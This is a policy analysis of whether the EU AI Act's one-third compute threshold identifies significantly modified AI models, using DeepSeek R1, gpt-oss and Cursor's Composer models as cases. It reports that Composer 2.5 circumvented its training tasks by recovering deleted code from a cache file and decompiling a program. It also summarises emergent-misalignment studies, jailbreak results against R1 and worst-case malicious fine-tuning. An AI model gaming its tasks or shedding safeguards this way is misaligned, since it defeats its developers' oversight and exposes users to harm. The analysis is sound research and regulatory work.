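Most of this doesn't work when downloads are anonymous. A developer can still attach a licence to its weights and publish its test results, but it doesn't know whom to audit, whose compute to track or whom to warn about a new danger. It also can't enforce a promise to cover its fines if it can't identify the company that made the promise. EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be used in bombs to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Applying the same rule to model weights would end anonymous downloads.

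A model can also lose its open-source status under the Act if its licence adds extra terms. Orrick notes that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, although the Commission accepts some specific safety restrictions on use. Losing that status matters less for systemic-risk models, which the open-source exemptions don't cover.

### Versions the original developer never sees

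The main objection to this view is that the original developer tests the model it releases, not every model that others later make from it. One team would need about 80 years to test 1,000 modified versions once each at the Code of Practice's 20 business days per evaluation. The developer would also first have to find the versions and get access to them. Williams and colleagues accept that original developers are unlikely to foresee or manage every risk from modifications.

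Defenders of this view must therefore rely on testing in advance. The original developer would test the most dangerous modifications it could think of, such as fine-tuning the model for cyberattacks, and leave a margin for improvements by others. This approach is more plausible for modifications that use little compute than for extensive retraining on data the developer has never seen. Its value depends on whether the capabilities developers find in their worst-case tests match or exceed those outsiders later achieve.

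Researchers could compare the original developer's evaluators with typical modifiers by giving both groups the same modified models, some with deliberately added dangerous skills, and seeing which group finds the problems. If modifiers did well once they had the original test results, sharing those results would be a better remedy than excusing modifiers from testing.

Records of actual harm would also be informative, but Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. They would be more willing to regulate modifiers if harm accumulated despite guidance and duties on original developers. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable when the harm is limited and reversible, but much harder to defend when the harm could be a biological attack.

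There is also little evidence on cost. The AI Office asked respondents how many models and companies they expected the rules to cover, and AFME answered without giving a number. To judge whether duties on modifiers would be disproportionate, the Commission would need to know how many companies each possible threshold would cover, what the tests would cost them, and how many would stop modifying models as a result.

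## Does the share of compute predict how much a model changes?

The European Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original compute to change a model significantly, and it assumes that most smaller ones won't. Nobody has tested this directly, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about two related models to check it in one case.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its general chat model, V3, in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, a month later. Both come from the same pre-trained model, V3-Base. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3-Base took 2,783,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and the further training that turned it into V3 took 5,000.

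R1 took more GPU hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 101,000 for a trial model called R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is 5.3% of what V3-Base took. Six times that total would still be less than one third of V3-Base's hours.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
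| Competitive programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

On Codeforces, the model went from beating 59% of human competitors to beating 96%. The table may understate the effect of the training, because DeepSeek had already distilled some reasoning ability from an R1-series model into V3. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training.

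R1 improved most in mathematics and competitive programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. It improved much less at repairing software, which Guo and colleagues attribute to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because they take so long to evaluate. The choice of tasks therefore seems to have strongly affected where the model improved, and a compute figure contains no information about that choice.

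GPU hours are also only a stand-in for FLOP, the unit the Guidelines use. Before DeepSeek disclosed its costs, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and about 20% as much, 6.1 × 10^23, for the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero. Epoch AI considered it conservative to double the second figure to allow for R1's own reinforcement learning, which brings the share to about 40%. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that R1 was above the one-third threshold.

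Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated per training step, and named this as its largest source of uncertainty. It assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers. Guo and colleagues give 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512. Over 10,400 steps that makes 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, Epoch AI's formula gives:

5.3 million answers × 10,000 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 operations ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

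This is about 0.5% of the pre-training compute, although R1-Zero took 3.6% of the GPU hours. The gap is plausible because chips do far fewer operations per hour when generating text one token at a time. The average length is an assumption, but it would have to be many times higher for the share to approach a third.

### If another company had made R1

Since DeepSeek made both models from one pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as the same model. If another company had made R1 from V3-Base when the Act's duties already applied, it would not have met the one-third criterion, because it would have used at most 5.3% of the original model's training compute. It would still have exceeded the much lower fixed threshold in the April 2025 draft, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

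Even as a provider, however, the company would have had only the lighter duties of Article 53. V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and R1 added little to that. Article 55 would have applied only if the Commission had designated the model. So the 10^25 threshold, more than the one-third criterion, is why nobody would have had to test for systemic risk in this case. The one-third criterion would matter for a model above 10^25 FLOP, where a company could use the same training method to produce a similar jump in ability without becoming responsible for testing the result.

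In the same project, DeepSeek fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from its R1 work. Epoch AI estimates that the data contains roughly 6.4 billion tokens. Two or three passes over it would total 13 to 19 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train its model. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models.

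### Large gains from very little training

Much smaller training sets can also have a large effect. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these in 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU hours. Qwen's developers had trained the original model on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning used less than 0.001% of the original compute.

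| Training data | GPU hours | AIME 2024 problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 8 |
| 1,000 random examples | about 7 | 11 |
| 1,000 selected examples | about 7 | 15 |
| All 59,000 examples | 394 | 16 |

With 56 times as much compute, the model solved one more problem. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more, since the selected set did better than the random one at about the same cost. With only 30 problems, though, a difference of four could easily be luck. (The researchers got the selected version to 17 by making it reason for longer before answering, which doesn't change the weights.)

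These gains depend on the smaller model copying good reasoning from a stronger one. The Guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model, so the compute figure leaves out the most likely source of the new ability.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an older study of such effects. It estimates how much more pre-training compute a model would have needed to match each improvement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites it for improvements equivalent to 5 to 20 times the original training compute. Many of the techniques in the 2023 paper, such as better prompts and access to tools, do not change the model's weights. The 2025 reasoning experiments are more relevant here because they measured the effect of changing the weights.

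### Changes in what a model tends to do

A model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, chosen to bring out the effect, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

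In control experiments, the effect did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code, or when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The second control used nearly the same answers as the original run, and all the runs used about the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold could have separated the run that produced the effect from the ones that did not.

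*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) later reported the same effect after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice, at rates of up to 40%. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. So a small amount of compute can broadly change a model's behaviour, for better or worse.

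It's less clear how much this matters for systemic risk. Many of the misaligned answers are crude, and a model that sometimes praises dictators isn't necessarily better at helping someone build a weapon. Still, a company that accidentally gave a highly capable model hostile tendencies by fine-tuning it would have changed the model's risk. The Guidelines' general test could cover such a change, but the compute criterion almost certainly wouldn't.

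R1 changed in both respects. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 sensitive questions to several models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Without DeepSeek's external safety filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 17.6% of the time and R1 25.2%. When the testers added prompts meant to get around the models' safeguards, those rates rose to 36.4% and 85.9%. The filter lowered R1's rate to 8.5% on the plain questions and 4.3% with the added prompts, but it is part of DeepSeek's own service and doesn't come with the downloadable weights.

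The two kinds of change can also make each other worse. Guo and colleagues warn that better reasoning makes the plans in R1's harmful answers more workable. Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards using far less than one third of the original compute.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

Some researchers doubt that training like R1's enables models to solve problems they couldn't already solve given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more problems.

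A simple formula shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the original model solves a problem 2% of the time and the trained model 60% of the time. The trained model is 30 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the original has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. On this view, the training made the model much more reliable at something it could already do. Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, which they found could give a model new reasoning patterns.

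Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek partly agree. They write that pre-trained models already hold substantial potential for complex reasoning. V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and reinforcement learning could select the better solutions from those it was already able to produce. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the same view in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a test of school mathematics while adjusting only 13 numbers. It's hard to see how so few numbers could store much new knowledge.

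Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that a model given hundreds of attempts often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts. This objection applies mainly to mathematics problems with short numerical answers, which are easier to guess than a working program.

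In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than most earlier experiments had. The trained model solved some kinds of task that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The training took about 16,000 GPU hours, which may be a tenth or more of the compute originally used to train so small a model. That would fit the Commission's expectation that larger modifications are more likely to produce something new, but it is one experiment on a very small model.

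The distinction may matter less for regulation than the debate suggests. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running an exploit against a copy of the target software, can make hundreds of attempts, so the original model may already be nearly as dangerous as the trained one. But someone trying to culture a pathogen can't test hundreds of bad protocols to find one that works, so going from 2% to 60% is close to gaining a new ability. R1 changed a great deal if "capabilities" in the Guidelines means what a user can rely on, but it may hardly have changed if the word means what a model can do with unlimited attempts.

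Yue and colleagues' result doesn't support the one-third criterion. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, a modification well above one third might add nothing new, while one far below it could still make a hidden ability easy to use. The result gives more support to keeping testing with the original developer, who could in principle find abilities that are already present.

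### Large modifications that change little

The criterion could also wrongly make a company the provider of a model that has barely changed. The usual argument for compute thresholds relies on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of pre-training data. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because the known scaling laws don't cover fine-tuning. If they are right, the evidence behind the 10^25 threshold is of little use for predicting the effect of a modification.

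The laws do predict what happens if a company simply continues pre-training on similar data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula for the error L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

For the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, the formula predicts an error of about 1.858 after training on 15 trillion tokens. A third more data lowers it to about 1.851, an improvement of 0.35%. The formula extrapolates from smaller models, and a small fall in average error can occur alongside a large gain on a particular task. But a company that crossed the threshold with more of the same data would probably have made a slightly better version of the original model. The Commission's expectation is more plausible if the new data differ from the old.

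Even specialised data don't guarantee a change. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained further on medical text with the general models they started from. On medical questions, the adapted models were better in only 12% of comparisons, statistically tied in 50% and worse in 38%. One adapted model, Meditron-70B, was trained on about 48 billion further tokens, or 2.4% of the 2 trillion used to train the original Llama 2. That is thousands of times the share in the s1 experiment.

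Fine-tuning these medical models still took far less than one third of the original models' training compute, so they don't show that the Commission is wrong about modifications above that share. There is very little public evidence on those larger modifications because outside companies have made so few.

### The growing share of compute after pre-training

The Commission expects more modifications to cross the threshold as companies spend more compute on them. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. More recent figures are often much higher:

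| Model | Released | Further training relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | GPU hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.3% | GPU hours |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | roughly 100% | xAI's launch presentation |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | DeepSeek's statement on cost |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | March 2026 | roughly 300% | a Cursor vice president's figure |

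The measures differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and companies may be more willing to publish impressive figures. But DeepSeek's share rose more than fiftyfold in a year, and two other companies have reported using at least as much compute after pre-training as during it.

Most of these companies were training their own models, which can't make them downstream modifiers. The same is true of MiniMax, another Chinese developer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax trained its M1 model on 7.5 trillion further tokens and then used about 258,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning. The further tokens alone would be more than one third of the original training tokens for any model first trained on fewer than 22.5 trillion. An outside company that had done this to MiniMax's earlier model might well have become a provider.

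Composer 2 is the clearest case of an outside company doing so much. Other outside modifications are still small. *Buy versus Build an LLM* also lists a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama from the SEA-LION project, adapted to South-East Asian languages. Its makers trained it on 200 billion more tokens, about 1.3% of Llama's roughly 15 trillion, and then on about 17 million pairs of instructions and answers. The project was substantial, taking about 76,000 GPU hours, but it would need to be about 25 times larger to reach one third.

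The rise in post-training compute also raises the threshold. If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning, both count toward the training compute of the original systemic-risk model, so the one-third threshold rises from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. More outside companies will become providers only if their compute use grows faster than the original developers'.

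The same trend weakens the link between compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, finds that pre-training compute has become a less reliable guide to what models can do, citing synthetic data, training that resembles self-play, and models that reason for longer before answering. It also notes that frequent updates make it harder to tell new models from modified ones. The study still considers training compute the best measure available before release for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but that is a different task from measuring how much one model differs from another.

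### What a decisive study would measure

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments that researchers published because the results were striking. It shows that small modifications can change a model a lot, but not how often they do. The case for testing every small fine-tune is much weaker if one in 10,000 produces a dangerous new ability than if one in 20 does. A decisive study would therefore include a random sample of the modified models that companies release, weighted toward the most widely used.

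It would also need controlled experiments that extend the ones Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed. Researchers would vary compute and data separately, testing ordinary text, reasoning traces and specialised technical material at each level of compute, including levels well above one third of the original model's training compute. If the choice of data explained much more of the variation in how much models changed than the amount of compute did, no other fraction would work much better than a third.

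For each model, they would measure:

- how often it succeeds at dangerous tasks with one attempt and with many;
- how often it gives harmful help when asked, and how it behaves on unrelated questions;
- how well the original does on the same tasks when testers try equally hard to bring out its abilities.

The last of these is easy to neglect. If testers give the modified model good tools and long reasoning time but run the original with default settings, they will credit the modification with gains that anyone could have got from the original.

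The results would give error rates for the criterion. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 modified models, of which 50 have changed significantly and 5 exceed the one-third threshold. If 4 of those 5 are among the 50, the criterion is right about most of the companies it makes providers, but it misses 46 of the 50 significantly changed models. A regulator could calculate the same figures for a 1% threshold, a consequence scan or a short set of capability tests, and compare how many significantly changed models each one misses and how many other models it includes.

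Cost is the main obstacle to testing large shares of compute on large models. Modifying V3-Base once with a third of its original compute would take about 930,000 GPU hours, or $1.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU hour, and the study would need dozens of such modifications. Researchers could instead test large shares on small models and small shares on large ones, with a few sizes in between to check whether the pattern holds as models grow.

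## Can the original developer foresee what others will do with open weights?

The European Commission requires companies that heavily modify a model to meet duties under Article 55 because it thinks the original provider can't foresee how large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, at least well enough for its own tests to cover them. That is doubtful for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, train them further and publish the result, and the original provider may never hear of it.

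### What the law requires when someone publishes weights

The open-source exemptions cover the two documentation duties and, for developers outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. The Commission reasons that an open release already makes public much of the information those documents would contain, but that published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or the training content. The exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models, so a developer that publishes such a model's weights has the same testing duties as one that keeps them private.

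The exemptions also require a free licence and no monetisation. A developer loses them if it allows only research use, requires companies with many users to obtain an extra licence, or offers the model only on its own paid platform. But a free licence may let modifiers release their versions on closed terms, so an open model can have derivatives that outsiders can't examine.

Uploading a model to a public repository can place it on the EU market, but only if the supply is commercial. Supply can be commercial even when the model is free, such as when a company gives it away to attract customers.

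A student who fine-tunes a model for fun and uploads it probably isn't acting commercially. Recital 109, which excludes non-professional developers, supports this, but the Guidelines give no example of a hobbyist. Whether hobbyists are exempt hardly matters under the one-third criterion, because few could afford that much training, but it would matter much more under the critics' criteria, which are based on changed capabilities. Someone who removed an open model's refusals as a hobby could meet such a criterion and still have no duties, because the Act wouldn't treat the upload as placing a model on the market. Under either rule, only the original developer's testing would cover that version.

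### Fine-tuning through the developer's interface

Some developers keep their weights private and let customers fine-tune the model through an interface. The customer supplies the data, and the training runs on the developer's computers. Control over the weights then helps to decide whether the developer or the customer is the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a Commission FAQ that similarly links the duties to the level of modification and to operational control.

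If the developer counts as the modifier, its duties under Article 55 extend to the fine-tuned version. This makes practical sense because the developer can inspect the customer's data, test the model before anyone uses it and switch it off if something goes wrong. It can do none of this once it has published the weights, so it has to rely much more on what it found out before release.

### What the Code of Practice tells developers to anticipate

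The Code of Practice requires evaluators to match likely attackers' skill at bringing out the model's abilities, and it lists fine-tuning as one of the methods. It doesn't specify how much compute a developer should assume others will spend on fine-tuning.

Several other provisions concern what happens to a model later:

- Safeguards must be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model. The developer also has to consider how likely they are to become less effective in future.
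- The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment.
- The developer's report to the AI Office must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for releasing the model would no longer hold.
- After release, the developer monitors the model. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, among other methods.
- The developer must update its report if new developments suggest that its assessment was materially wrong.

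Together these rules are demanding for open-weight models, because a filter on the developer's own service doesn't protect downloaded copies. The developer has to show either that the safeguards inside the weights survive fine-tuning or that the model is acceptable without them. If someone later publishes a derivative with a dangerous new skill, the developer may have to reassess the original, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. The Code mentions initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard, and it may be the most useful one for these models.

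A developer could meet the Code's standard by matching every plausible attacker and still underestimate what a software company with a large training budget will achieve, because that company isn't an attacker. If the company sells its improved model, an attacker can use it without training anything. The safety margin is supposed to allow for such improvements, but Samwald and colleagues leave its size to the developer.

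### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tested the possible effects of later fine-tuning before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways malicious people could modify the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model, and whether it would then give people more dangerous capabilities than they could already get from other models. They fine-tuned versions for biology and for cybersecurity, but left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and unlikely to reach it through fine-tuning.

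Their imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure budget in dollars for chips, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. At $2 per hour, that budget buys between 500,000 and 5 million chip-hours. If the chips were as efficient as in the Commission's example, this would be roughly 0.9 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That range includes the largest modification, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that wouldn't make someone the provider of a model just above the systemic-risk threshold. (Reinforcement learning usually gets fewer operations out of each chip-hour, so the real figures would be lower.)

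In biology, the researchers compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often by little. In further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

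The training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which specialised training didn't fix. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either field, even after fine-tuning.

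This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes estimate a rough upper limit on what modest modifications will achieve, but weaker evidence that developers in general can. OpenAI used its best training methods, and a less experienced developer might draw less capability from its own model and so underestimate the limit. Wallace and colleagues also had little specialised training data. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning and acknowledge that further pre-training might add knowledge the model lacked. Legitimate companies often start with further pre-training.

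The tests also reflect the methods of 2025, but people will be able to fine-tune the same weights for years, with better data and help from stronger models. Wallace and colleagues tried training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions to hacking puzzles, and it didn't help. That is somewhat reassuring, but a similar approach produced large gains in mathematics in the s1 experiment.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, but the result is harder to interpret. It didn't fine-tune the rivals, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But OpenAI warns against judging each release only by how much risk it adds, because a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level.

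### Three modifiers in a row

The one-third criterion has a similar problem when several companies modify a model one after another. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it a systemic-risk model. Firm A downloads it, adds 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training and publishes the result. Firm B does the same with A's model, and firm C with B's. Training the final model has taken 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and the three modifications together used 90% as much compute as the original training.

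The Guidelines compare the compute used for "the modification" with that of "the original model". They don't explain what either phrase means in a chain like this, so there are at least three ways to calculate the share:

| Firm | Compute of the model it received (FLOP) | Its own training, relative to the model it received | Its own training, relative to the first model | All modifications so far, relative to the first model |
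|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 3.9 × 10^25 | 23% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 4.8 × 10^25 | 19% | 30% | 90% |

If each firm compares its work with the model it received, the threshold rises at every step, from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Three firms that each stayed just below it could together add about 137% of the original compute. If each firm compares its work with the first model, the threshold stays at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and all three are still below it. A firm becomes a provider only under the method in the last column.

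The wording gives some support to the middle reading. The first developer is the only provider in the chain so far, so its model is the natural "original", and the compute used for a firm's modification would ordinarily mean the compute that firm used. But the middle reading fits badly with the Commission's reasoning. If the first developer can't foresee the effect of a single modification of just over 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, it surely can't foresee the effect of modifications totaling 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP by three firms it may never have heard of.

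Adding up all the modifications would fit that reasoning better, but then anyone who made a tiny change to C's model would inherit the 90% and become a provider. The Commission could avoid this by restarting the count whenever someone becomes a provider. B's version would then count as a new original, with B as its provider, and C would have added only 19% to it.

B might still object that it did no more training than A. It would also need to know how much A did, and a careless or anonymous publisher may not have recorded it. The Commission could require a minimum contribution from each firm, so that someone who added 4% after A's 30% didn't become responsible for everything. (A single company could also split its training on purpose, which is a matter for enforcement.)

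As things stand, the first developer is probably the only company in the chain with duties under Article 55, and A, B and C don't have to tell it what they did.

### Composer 2

Only one outside company, Cursor, modified the base model to make Composer 2, but the modification was very large. The base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

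Cursor used Kimi through a hosted platform, but it seems to have controlled the weights, which is a strong reason to treat it as the modifier. According to its report, the company updated all the parameters on its own training cluster and sent the new weights to the platform's operator, Fireworks AI, which used them to generate the model's attempts at coding tasks.

Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute, but his post, as quoted by Dataconomy, doesn't give a unit, and he may have meant chip-hours or cost. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the added training was about seven times as large a proportion of the original compute in chip-hours as in FLOP. If the same were true of Cursor's training, its proportion would fall from 300% to about 42%, still above one third. The proportion in FLOP could also be above 300%, because Cursor used newer chips and low-precision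 arithmetic, which allow more operations per hour, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

So Cursor very probably exceeded the one-third threshold. Whether Composer 2 also exceeded 10^25 FLOP in total is less certain, because that depends on how many tokens Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. The Guidelines' simple formula, with 32 billion active parameters, gives these estimates:

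| Tokens used for Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 (FLOP) | Composer 2, if Kimi was a quarter of the total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |

Composer 2 passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 13 trillion training tokens. Moonshot probably did, since Meta used roughly 15 trillion for Llama and Alibaba up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. But the margin is small, and if Robinson's figure wasn't in FLOP, the total compute could be well below the threshold.

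Kimi K2.5 would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if Moonshot had trained it on about 52 trillion tokens, or had used a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Moonshot therefore probably had no duty under Article 55 to foresee what others would do with the weights. If Composer 2 is above the threshold and Cursor supplies it in the EU, Cursor would be the first company in the chain with duties under Article 55. If Composer 2's total is below the threshold, Cursor would only have to document its changes, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk.

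Moonshot could certainly have guessed that someone would train its model to write better software. How much better is another matter:

| Coding test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The gain is largest on Cursor's own benchmark, which favours a model trained with the same tools, and it almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual using Moonshot's figure. But Cursor also found that both the model's average result and its best result over several attempts improved during reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training added new abilities as well as making existing ones more reliable. If so, Moonshot might have missed some of the new abilities even if it had tested Kimi K2.5 very thoroughly.

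The next version, Composer 2.5, was also built on Kimi K2.5 and behaved in ways that Moonshot would have found even harder to predict. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found unexpected ways around its training tasks. In one case, it worked out the format of a leftover cache file to recover code that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. Although neither case was an attack, attackers use similar skills, and only Cursor could have seen the model develop them.

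According to *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), Cursor's own training made up 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If that is right and the figure is in FLOP, the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP as long as Moonshot trained the base model on at least 8 trillion tokens. VentureBeat points out that any firm building a specialised product can start from the same kind of open model, so more companies may end up in Cursor's position. The Act doesn't require the provider of a base model below 10^25 FLOP to assess systemic risk, so the Commission can't rely on that provider's foresight.

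## Can the one-third criterion be checked and enforced?

Although Cursor has published a technical report and a rough ratio for Composer 2, it still takes several assumptions to conclude that the company probably crossed the one-third threshold. This complicates the Commission's main argument for using compute, which is that companies can assess it easily. A company can do so for its own training if it has the logs, but it is much harder for a regulator, or for a modifier trying to find out how much compute the original developer used.

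### Two ways to estimate compute

The European Commission lets a firm use any method that is accurate enough. The annex to the Guidelines describes two, both of which appear in the earlier examples. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the firm calculates each period separately and adds the results.

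A cloud company's invoice shows the number of chips and the hours, and the chip's manufacturer publishes the peak speed. But the share of that speed the chips achieved has to come from the firm's own measurements, and an outsider can only assume a value. Using the wrong published speed can also distort the estimate. An H100 chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both equally. A firm that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but looked up the 16-bit speed could report about half the compute it used.

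The architecture method, which for dense language models is the formula 6 × P × D, needs no information about chips but requires a reliable count of the training tokens.

The two methods can give very different results, as one of the Commission's own examples suggests. Model H in the annex has a billion parameters. The Commission estimated its compute from 370,000 hours on H100 chips at an assumed 50% of peak speed, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the architecture formula, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest training set in the annex. It seems more likely that the chips ran well below 50% of peak speed, or that some of the hours went on other work, than that the developer used that many tokens.

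### The 30% margin

An estimate must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a firm can meet this requirement and still place a modification on the wrong side of the one-third threshold. Suppose a firm's modification of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 36% of the original compute. This would take 7.3 million chip-hours at half of peak speed. If the firm assumes that its chips achieved only 41.5% of peak speed, it estimates 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, or 30% of the original compute. The true figure is 20% above the estimate, which is within the allowed margin, and the firm concludes that it isn't a provider.

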